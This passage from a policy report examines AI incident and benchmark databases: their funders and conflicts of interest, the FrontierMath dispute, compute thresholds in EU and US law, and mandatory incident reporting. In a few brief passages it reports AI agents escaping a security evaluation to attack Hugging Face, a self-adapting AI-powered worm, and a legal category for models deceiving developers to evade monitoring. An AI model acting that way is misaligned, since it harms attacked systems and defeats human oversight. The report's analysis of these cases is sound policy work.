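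### Funders, customers and suppliers

Companies that appear in a database sometimes help pay for it. AIID began with help from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose first funders included Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google, IBM and Microsoft, according to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. The Partnership treats corporate money as general support, so a donor can't attach it to a particular project. That makes it harder for a company to buy a favourable record, but the Partnership could still be reluctant to upset its largest donors.

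Model rankings have a more direct conflict of interest, because the companies being ranked are also potential customers. Roof and Drew report in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* that LMArena, which runs the chatbot leaderboard, evaluates models for OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft. Artificial Analysis has investors with interests in the industry, such as Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face. It tries to prevent special treatment with a "mystery shopper" policy, which Podverse describes as registering accounts that don't use Artificial Analysis's web domain.

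METR also depends somewhat on AI companies for free model access, so a company that dislikes its findings could make future testing harder or more expensive. METR's founder acknowledged in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". At the time, METR was open to donations from AI company employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding. It has since banned donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

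Databases can also share funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences each support both Epoch and METR. Coefficient Giving is not on METR's donor list, but it is by far the largest funder in the field. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts its AI safety donations at $400 million in 2025, compared with $60 million from Longview Philanthropy, which does support METR.

Coefficient Giving is more likely to influence which databases exist than what they report. Nothing suggests that it has told Epoch what to publish, and sharing a funder doesn't make two measurements wrong. In March 2026, it gave Epoch $2.74 million to track data centres, two months after AIID had asked the public for help with its hosting bill. A journalist may find precise figures on computing power but poor ones on harm to workers partly because funders have paid for more work on computing power.

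AIM depends heavily on its suppliers. Event Registry provides all its news, OpenAI's models classify it, and the OECD processes the data on Microsoft's cloud service. If Event Registry dropped a group of newspapers, the incident total could fall without any change in harm. If OpenAI retired a model, the OECD would have to replace it, which might create another break in the series.

OpenAI's models also classify stories about OpenAI. There is no evidence that their classifications favor the company, and the OECD could check for bias by running another developer's model on the same stories. It could also reduce its dependence on Event Registry by finishing the public submission process it is developing.

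Epoch has a different kind of financial interest because it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. It argues that if the shares rose, it would have more money when its work mattered most. The shares also give it a stake in the success of an industry it measures, though a diversified portfolio limits how much it could gain from any one estimate.

### The FrontierMath dispute

FrontierMath is Epoch's benchmark of very difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot, and OpenAI then commissioned 300 problems. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, under agreements to keep the problems secret. Most believed only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

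Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of the problems, when other leading models had solved less than 2%, as Fortune (2025) reported. The fifth version of Epoch's paper, released that day, was the first to thank OpenAI for its support.

In January 2025, an Epoch contractor revealed in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many contributors hadn't known about the funding. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized in a reply and confirmed that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions. He explained that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing this. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but the agreement was only verbal.

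Several readers objected that a promise not to train on the problems wasn't enough. OpenAI could still test many experimental models on FrontierMath and keep whichever designs scored best, while its competitors had no copy. Contributors who thought they were helping to warn the public about dangerous capabilities might have helped a developer build those capabilities faster.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gave a fuller account. OpenAI owned the 300 problems, and Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly. But the contract did not stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. Epoch told only some of them, and was responsible for that part of the failure.

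Besiroglu had also mentioned a separate set of problems that would let Epoch verify OpenAI's results. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that this set was still in development and that Epoch hadn't yet verified the 25% score. In the final arrangement, OpenAI would see the wording of 50 problems but not their solutions.

The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. OpenAI had originally tested a different version, and Epoch had since changed the benchmark, so this score doesn't show that OpenAI had cheated.

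A better test came in 2026 with another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compared the model's results on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its results on the rest. FrontierMath's hardest problems are in Tier 4.

| Problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch withheld the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

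If having the solutions had helped, the model should have done better in the middle column. It did so in Tiers 1–3 but not in Tier 4, and neither difference was statistically significant. But the samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in Tiers 1–3 runs from about −4 to 25 percentage points, so a moderate advantage is still possible.

Keeping the FrontierMath problems private protects them from AI companies' training data, but it also meant that few outside mathematicians could find the mistakes. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had found apparently fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

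Epoch now discloses OpenAI's funding and access beside the results, and Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) repeats the notice. In July 2026, Epoch launched a collection of unsolved problems that it owns outright, with three mathematicians on an editorial board. Anyone can buy access to the programs that check solutions, but according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, OpenAI was the only buyer at launch. Epoch now controls these problems but still earns money from OpenAI, whose models it tests.

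### Public money in computer security

Governments have paid for databases of software flaws for much longer. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the catalogue that inspired AIID's "issues", gives each known flaw a number. The non-profit MITRE runs it under contract to the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. NIST's National Vulnerability Database then adds details such as the flaw's severity and the products it affects, which help companies decide what to fix first.

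In February 2024, NIST sharply reduced the number of flaws it analysed, which it blamed on a growing volume of flaws and a change in support from other agencies. By late May, NIST had not analysed 11,885 (93%) of the 12,720 new entries since the slowdown, according to the security company VulnCheck.

NIST hired a contractor and expected to clear the backlog by the end of September, but missed that date. Although NIST was working at its old speed again by March 2025, submissions had risen 32% in 2024 and the backlog was still growing.

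On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned CVE's board that its contract to run the programme would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment. Some board members announced a CVE Foundation, meant to end the programme's dependence on a single government sponsor. In May, the EU's cybersecurity agency opened its own vulnerability database.

Public funding had given competing companies and governments a free, common numbering system for 25 years. But it had not guaranteed enough analysts when the workload grew, or a month's notice of a possible closure. An AI incident database with one government funder could have the same problems.

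A government funder could also appear in the database. AIID's records include the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and a minister might be less willing to fund a database that documented a failure in their own department.

Support for a public AI database has grown. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reported that the non-profit Future Society had called for a national database in the US and several other research organisations backed the idea. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recommends that governments start with security incidents, because they have long experience collecting that data. He expects more resistance to records of harm, which people could use to sue powerful companies.

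Software companies can issue CVE numbers for flaws in their own products, which creates a conflict of interest, so the programme has a formal dispute process and can mark a record as "disputed". An incident database could use the same label when a company contests an entry, without giving the company the power to remove it.

### Which safeguards help

Publishing funding sources and amounts is the easiest safeguard to adopt. Epoch's list lets readers see that one donor supplied nearly all the listed money, which a list of names alone would hide. FrontierMath shows that contributors also need this information before they decide whether to take part. Curators can refuse contracts that let a funder keep its role secret.

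Recusal helps when only one person has a conflict. GovAI, an AI policy institute, asks people with strong conflicts to stay out of discussions they could bias (*Conflict of Interest*). Recusal is harder for a small team. If one of AIID's two incident editors steps aside, the other has to decide alone. Recusal also can't fix a conflict that affects everyone, such as reliance on one donor for most of the payroll.

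An outside board could help if it had the power to hear appeals and publish its decisions. Three people with no financial ties to the curator or the company involved could review a handful of disputed AIID records each year. They would need access to the evidence, and they would need fixed terms so that the curator couldn't replace them after an unwelcome ruling.

Open licences and mirrored data protect users if a funder withdraws or a curator closes. Anyone can copy AIID's data and continue the database, as long as they follow its licence. But Epoch can't share the original FrontierMath problems without OpenAI's written permission. AIM's users also have less freedom than AIID's, because publishers keep the rights to the news articles.

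When CVE's contract nearly expired, its past records were already available on GitHub, but companies would still have needed someone to coordinate the numbering of new flaws. Mirrors could help AIID even while the database is running normally, because moving bulk downloads to another host would reduce the traffic that raised its costs.

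## How curators' choices affect policy debates

Curators' choices can affect policy when officials adopt a database's definitions, quote its totals, or set a legal threshold on a quantity that curators estimate. A company can dispute a single AIID record with the editors, but a definition or total is harder to contest once officials have built a policy on it. One can test how much a policy claim depends on a curator's choice by changing that choice and checking whether the claim still holds.

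### The OECD's incidents and the EU's serious incidents

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm. These harms resemble the OECD's four classes, but most have a higher threshold.

| Kind of harm | OECD incident | EU serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Injury or harm to health | Death or serious harm to health |
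| Infrastructure | Disruption of critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Rights | Violations of human rights, or breaches of laws on fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights | Breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights |
| Property and surroundings | Harm to property, communities or the environment | Serious harm to property or the environment |

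Losing €500 to a deepfake scam is harm to property, so the scam counts as an incident under the OECD definition, but it is unlikely to count as a serious incident under the EU AI Act. The Act's definition also leaves out hazards, so it doesn't cover near misses.

The wording is similar probably because the Act influenced the OECD's curators, not the other way around. The European Commission's first draft of the Act, from April 2021, already had the phrase "directly or indirectly leads" and the clause on critical infrastructure. The OECD published its definitions three years later.

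Suppose a minister cites the thousands of incidents in AIM to justify the Act's reporting duty. AIM would list fewer incidents if it used the Act's definition, though nobody knows how many fewer. The minister could still claim that AI causes serious incidents, because a few well-documented deaths are enough to support that, but could not use AIM's total to estimate how many reports regulators should expect.

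### The OECD's 29 reporting criteria

The OECD has also designed a standard form for incident reports. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started with 88 possible criteria from four sources: AIID, AIM, the OECD's AI classification scheme and its product recall portal. They kept ten criteria that appeared in at least three of the four sources, such as the country and the people affected. They then added 19 they considered essential, such as who submitted the report.

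Three of the four sources belong to the OECD, so a criterion could pass the "three of four" rule without appearing in AIID. But AIID staff members McGregor and Paeth contributed to the work. Officials from the European Commission and NIST were among the expert group's co-chairs.

Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory:

- title
- description
- how the AI system relates to the incident
- information about the submitter
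- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

A valid report under the OECD's framework can omit the date, the country, the AI system and the company that made it. Two governments following the framework could therefore be unable to tell whether they had received reports of the same event. If the OECD made the date and the system's name mandatory, matching reports would be much easier, but people who didn't know these details might not report at all.

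None of the 29 criteria covers how much people use the system. The closest is "breadth of deployment", which ranges from a pilot project to widespread use across sectors and countries. Even if every country adopted the form, an analyst couldn't calculate a rate of harm from it alone.

Perset and colleagues intend the framework to complement national reporting rules, and governments can add mandatory fields. They also want AIM to accept public submissions in this format and to tag news stories with the same criteria. The framework has already had some effect on the EU's plans. When the European Commission consulted on draft guidance for serious incidents in September 2025, it listed alignment with AIM and the OECD framework among its aims. This is better evidence of influence than the similar definitions, because the Commission named its source and the framework came first.

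### How totals reach policymakers through the AI Index

Stanford University publishes its annual AI Index partly for policymakers, who can find one figure there instead of searching a database. The 2024 edition reported 123 AIID incidents for 2023. The 2025 edition reported 233 for 2024 and gave the increase as 56.4%, which implies that the 2023 total had been revised to about 149.

AIID's total for 2023 had therefore grown by about 26 incidents between the two editions. If the Index had compared each year's total as first published, the rise would have been 89%. 2024 set a record either way, but the growth rate depends heavily on which version of the 2023 total the Index uses. Neither rate adjusts for the growing use of AI.

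A reader who sees only "233 incidents" also misses AIID's warnings that its records include near harm and allegations, and that editors are still adding old cases.

Caveats can disappear within a single official document. In the introduction to the OECD's reporting framework, Perset and colleagues write that the frequency of *reported* incidents and hazards rises as people use more AI. In the executive summary, which officials are more likely to read, they write that "an increase in AI incidents is inevitable". This stronger claim is true only if harm per use doesn't fall faster than use grows, and counts of reported incidents can't establish that.

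The Index also turns Epoch's list of notable models into a comparison between countries.

| Notable models released in | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (2024 edition) | 61 | 15 | 21 (EU only) |
| 2024 (2025 edition) | 40 | 15 | 3 |

Europe's count fell from 21 models to three between the two editions, probably at least partly because of which models Epoch had found and judged notable. A reader comparing the editions could take the drop to mean that European AI research had collapsed in a year. The Index also credits a model to a country if at least one author works at an institution there, so a joint project can count for two countries.

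The American lead over China is more reliable. To erase it for 2024, Epoch's staff would need to have missed 25 more Chinese models than American ones. The ratio of nearly three to one is much less reliable, because a broader definition of "notable" could change it considerably. The ratio also doesn't mean that American models were three times as good, and the same 2025 edition reported that the best Chinese models had nearly caught up on several major benchmarks.

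Mario Draghi gave a similar statistic in his 2024 report on European competitiveness for the European Commission, putting the American share of "foundational" AI models since 2017 at around 70%. This is a different category from Epoch's notable models, so neither figure can be used to check the other. Draghi's broader argument that Europe had fallen behind would still hold if the share were 60%, and he supported it with other evidence, such as Europe's weak position in cloud computing.

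### Training compute as a legal threshold

Lawmakers have used training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. Epoch AI, in its newsletter with Google DeepMind staff, explains that compute is attractive for this purpose because developers roughly plan it before training starts, auditors can check it afterwards, and it is comparable across companies.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The US used a higher threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP, in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and in a 2025 export rule. The Trump administration revoked the order and dropped the rule, but California adopted the same threshold in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53).

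*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) supported compute thresholds but called compute an imperfect proxy for risk, since some models trained with little compute could be dangerous and some trained with a lot could be harmless. It also warned that better algorithms were gradually reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability level.

When the EU drafted its AI Act, initial training accounted for 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch's newsletter. By 2025, the compute used for reasoning training was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months. As other kinds of training make up more of the total, the rules for counting training compute matter more.

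The EU AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data towards a model's total, but Epoch's estimates exclude it. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on training and another 25% of that on synthetic data. Epoch would record 9 × 10²⁴, just under the Act's threshold of 10²⁵, while the Act's total would be about 1.1 × 10²⁵. A regulator who used Epoch's database to find models above the threshold would miss this one.

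### Forecasting how many models will cross the lines

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, 103 to 306 models will exceed the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold and 45 to 148 will exceed the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. If this forecast is right, a rule written for a handful of models could soon apply to hundreds.

The forecast relies on Epoch's data on notable models, so it probably misses some less prominent models above the compute thresholds. Overestimates of compute would instead raise the forecast's count.

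In the forecast, raising the threshold tenfold cuts the number of models above it by a little more than half. By a rough calculation, if every estimate were four times too high and the count kept falling at the same rate above 10²⁶, the forecast for that threshold would drop from 45–148 models to about 27–96. Dozens of models would probably still cross it, but an agency that planned its staffing around the original upper figure of 148 would hire too many people.

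The forecast also does not estimate how many models regulators will oversee. For example, a company may never offer a model in the EU, and California applies its strictest duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. A rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would capture only about 14 to 16 new models a year, according to their median forecasts. This would keep the workload steady, but a single bad estimate for the largest model would shift the threshold for every other model.

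### Capable models below 10²⁶

Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP reopened the debate over where policy should set the compute threshold. The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a 10²⁶ threshold on its own could miss some highly capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

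Anthropic supported SB 53 with its 10²⁶ threshold but called the number a starting point. Since June 2026, it has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expected this change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research.

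Outside estimates of training compute may have made a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold look more reliable at capturing frontier models than it was. Suppose a database puts a leading model at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the true figure is a quarter of that, or 7.5 × 10²⁵. California's law, which uses the 10²⁶ threshold, would appear to cover the model when it doesn't. The error wouldn't affect whether the model exceeds the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, because both figures are far above it.

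The disclosure also worried people who want governments to agree on limits to AI development. LessWrong user backslashN pointed to a proposal called Plan A, under which researchers could safely publish better algorithms because inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than the plan's designers assumed, smaller, unmonitored clusters could be enough. Another LessWrong user concluded that secret projects would be easier, so a pause couldn't last as long.

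Vladimir Nesov was less alarmed. He argued that the important question is how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require. If a model needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and algorithms then became three times as efficient, a rival would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it. That may be true for now, but by the same calculation, the rival would need only about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after another threefold improvement.

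OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested another measure in November. Companies would set common limits based partly on pretraining loss and wouldn't cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but saw drawbacks in basing limits on loss. One difficulty is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning.

### Mandatory reporting

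*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reports that only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. China's rules mainly concern illegal content, which companies must report to the government. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws that include incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

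| Law | What companies must report | To whom, and how fast | What the public gets | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authorities, within 15 days at most; sooner for deaths and infrastructure | No public register of incidents | Commission proposed in 2025 to delay the main high-risk rules |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | The EU's AI Office, without undue delay | No public register of incidents | Duties began in August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers in August 2026 |
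| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Anonymised annual summary, from 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents involving frontier models | A state office, within 72 hours | Annual reports | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 |

California's definition of a critical safety incident is much narrower than any database's. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

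The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face tested this definition. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California said the attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. McCandlish blamed the 10²⁶ compute threshold. But a lower compute threshold might not have made the attack reportable, because nobody is known to have been hurt. The category for deception also excludes behaviour during an evaluation designed to elicit it, and the agents had escaped from a security evaluation. To require reports of similar attacks, California may have to change its definition of an incident as well as its definition of a frontier model.

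GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report first published by the Carnegie Endowment, defends SB 53 as a way to produce evidence. Governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. The law therefore requires companies to disclose how they manage risk and lets officials check their claims. But the report lists basic decisions that California has to make, including which companies to cover and how to sort incoming reports. It also recommends that the state ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

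These laws won't replace public databases, because most entries in AIID and AIM fall outside their reporting requirements. For example, the laws don't cover a gang that clones voices, which isn't a frontier developer, or the Dutch benefits scandal, which didn't involve a frontier model.

The new reports may not add much to the databases either. AIID requires specific events, so if California wrote in an anonymised summary only that companies had reported six incidents, all six could stay out of the database even though the state had the details. If California instead published a redacted record of each event, editors could add all six. US regulators already do this for self-driving cars. They have required companies to report certain crashes since 2021, and they publish data on individual cases.

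Official reporting systems and independent databases coexist in other industries. Wei and Heim studied nine safety-critical industries and found that eight had reporting systems beyond independent databases. For dams, an independent directory combines records from several federal programmes, engineers and private collections. AIID has no comparable supply of official records, and most of its top contributors come from civil society.

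Aviation shows the value of collecting reports from more than one group. By one estimate, 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the US aviation regulator. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in its database and added details to another 7% that others had also submitted. A reporting system limited to AI developers would miss similar information from users, victims and the companies that build products on the models.

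Secrecy has a purpose, though. Wei and Heim explain that people are less willing to admit mistakes if a regulator can fine them for what they disclose. A system designed for learning may therefore need confidentiality, while one designed for accountability needs enough publicity for outsiders to press for action. They find that systems rarely achieve both goals and suggest that governments may need a separate system for each.

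### Incidents beyond frontier models

In an October 2026 memo, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang welcomed New York's RAISE Act but argued that it doesn't equip the state to monitor AI agents, open models or increasingly efficient ones. They cited a University of Toronto experiment in which researchers built a computer worm powered by publicly available AI models running on local machines. The worm changed its strategy as it spread from one device to the next.

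Matias and Zhang proposed judging risk by a system's autonomy, its access to tools and the setting in which people use it. They also asked for reports from the whole supply chain, because the developer of an open model can't see what happens after someone downloads it. They recommended common standards for reporting and investigating incidents, cheaper ways to report, and strong rules on conflicts of interest.

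Their criteria would probably cover the Toronto worm's AI system, however much compute its models had used. But a laboratory demonstration that harmed nobody wouldn't normally count as an incident in AIID or under the EU's definition. A regulator who wanted early warning of such worms would have to collect hazards too, and to decide, as the OECD does, which dangers are plausible enough to record.

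Compute thresholds have one practical advantage over the memo's criteria. A developer can calculate the number of operations before releasing a model, but two reasonable people could disagree about how autonomous an agent is. The criteria would need worked examples, like AIID's, before companies could apply them consistently.

### Whether the numbers change anyone's mind

Sceptics can accept all these cases and still doubt that curators have much influence. A politician who has already decided to regulate AI can look for a chart of rising incidents, while an opponent can look for one that shows China catching up. In 1979, Carol Weiss, a scholar of how governments use research, described this as using research for political ammunition.

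California's experience offers some support for the sceptics. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broad AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed a narrower one, SB 53, a year later. Eight of the state's members of Congress had intervened in the debate over SB 1047. Incident totals rose throughout, so they can't by themselves explain why one bill was vetoed and the other signed.

The compute debate is also weaker evidence of curators' influence than it might seem. Anthropic called for a lower threshold in June, six months before it published the information that most clearly supported the change. The company was presumably relying on its own training records, which were not in any public database.

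Evidence can change policy in other fields. In an experiment published in 2021, Hjort, Moreira, Rao and Santini invited randomly selected Brazilian mayors to a session on research showing that reminder letters to taxpayers increase tax payments. Municipalities whose mayors learned of the research were about 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. But reminder letters are cheap and have few opponents. Rules for frontier AI affect powerful companies, so evidence alone may have a smaller effect.

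No comparable experiment seems to exist for AI databases. The December disclosure provides a partial test, because it changed what outsiders believed about compute without changing the models. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. If the department recommends a lower threshold and cites the new figures, that would be evidence that the figures influenced its recommendation, although Anthropic's lobbying for the same change could also explain it.
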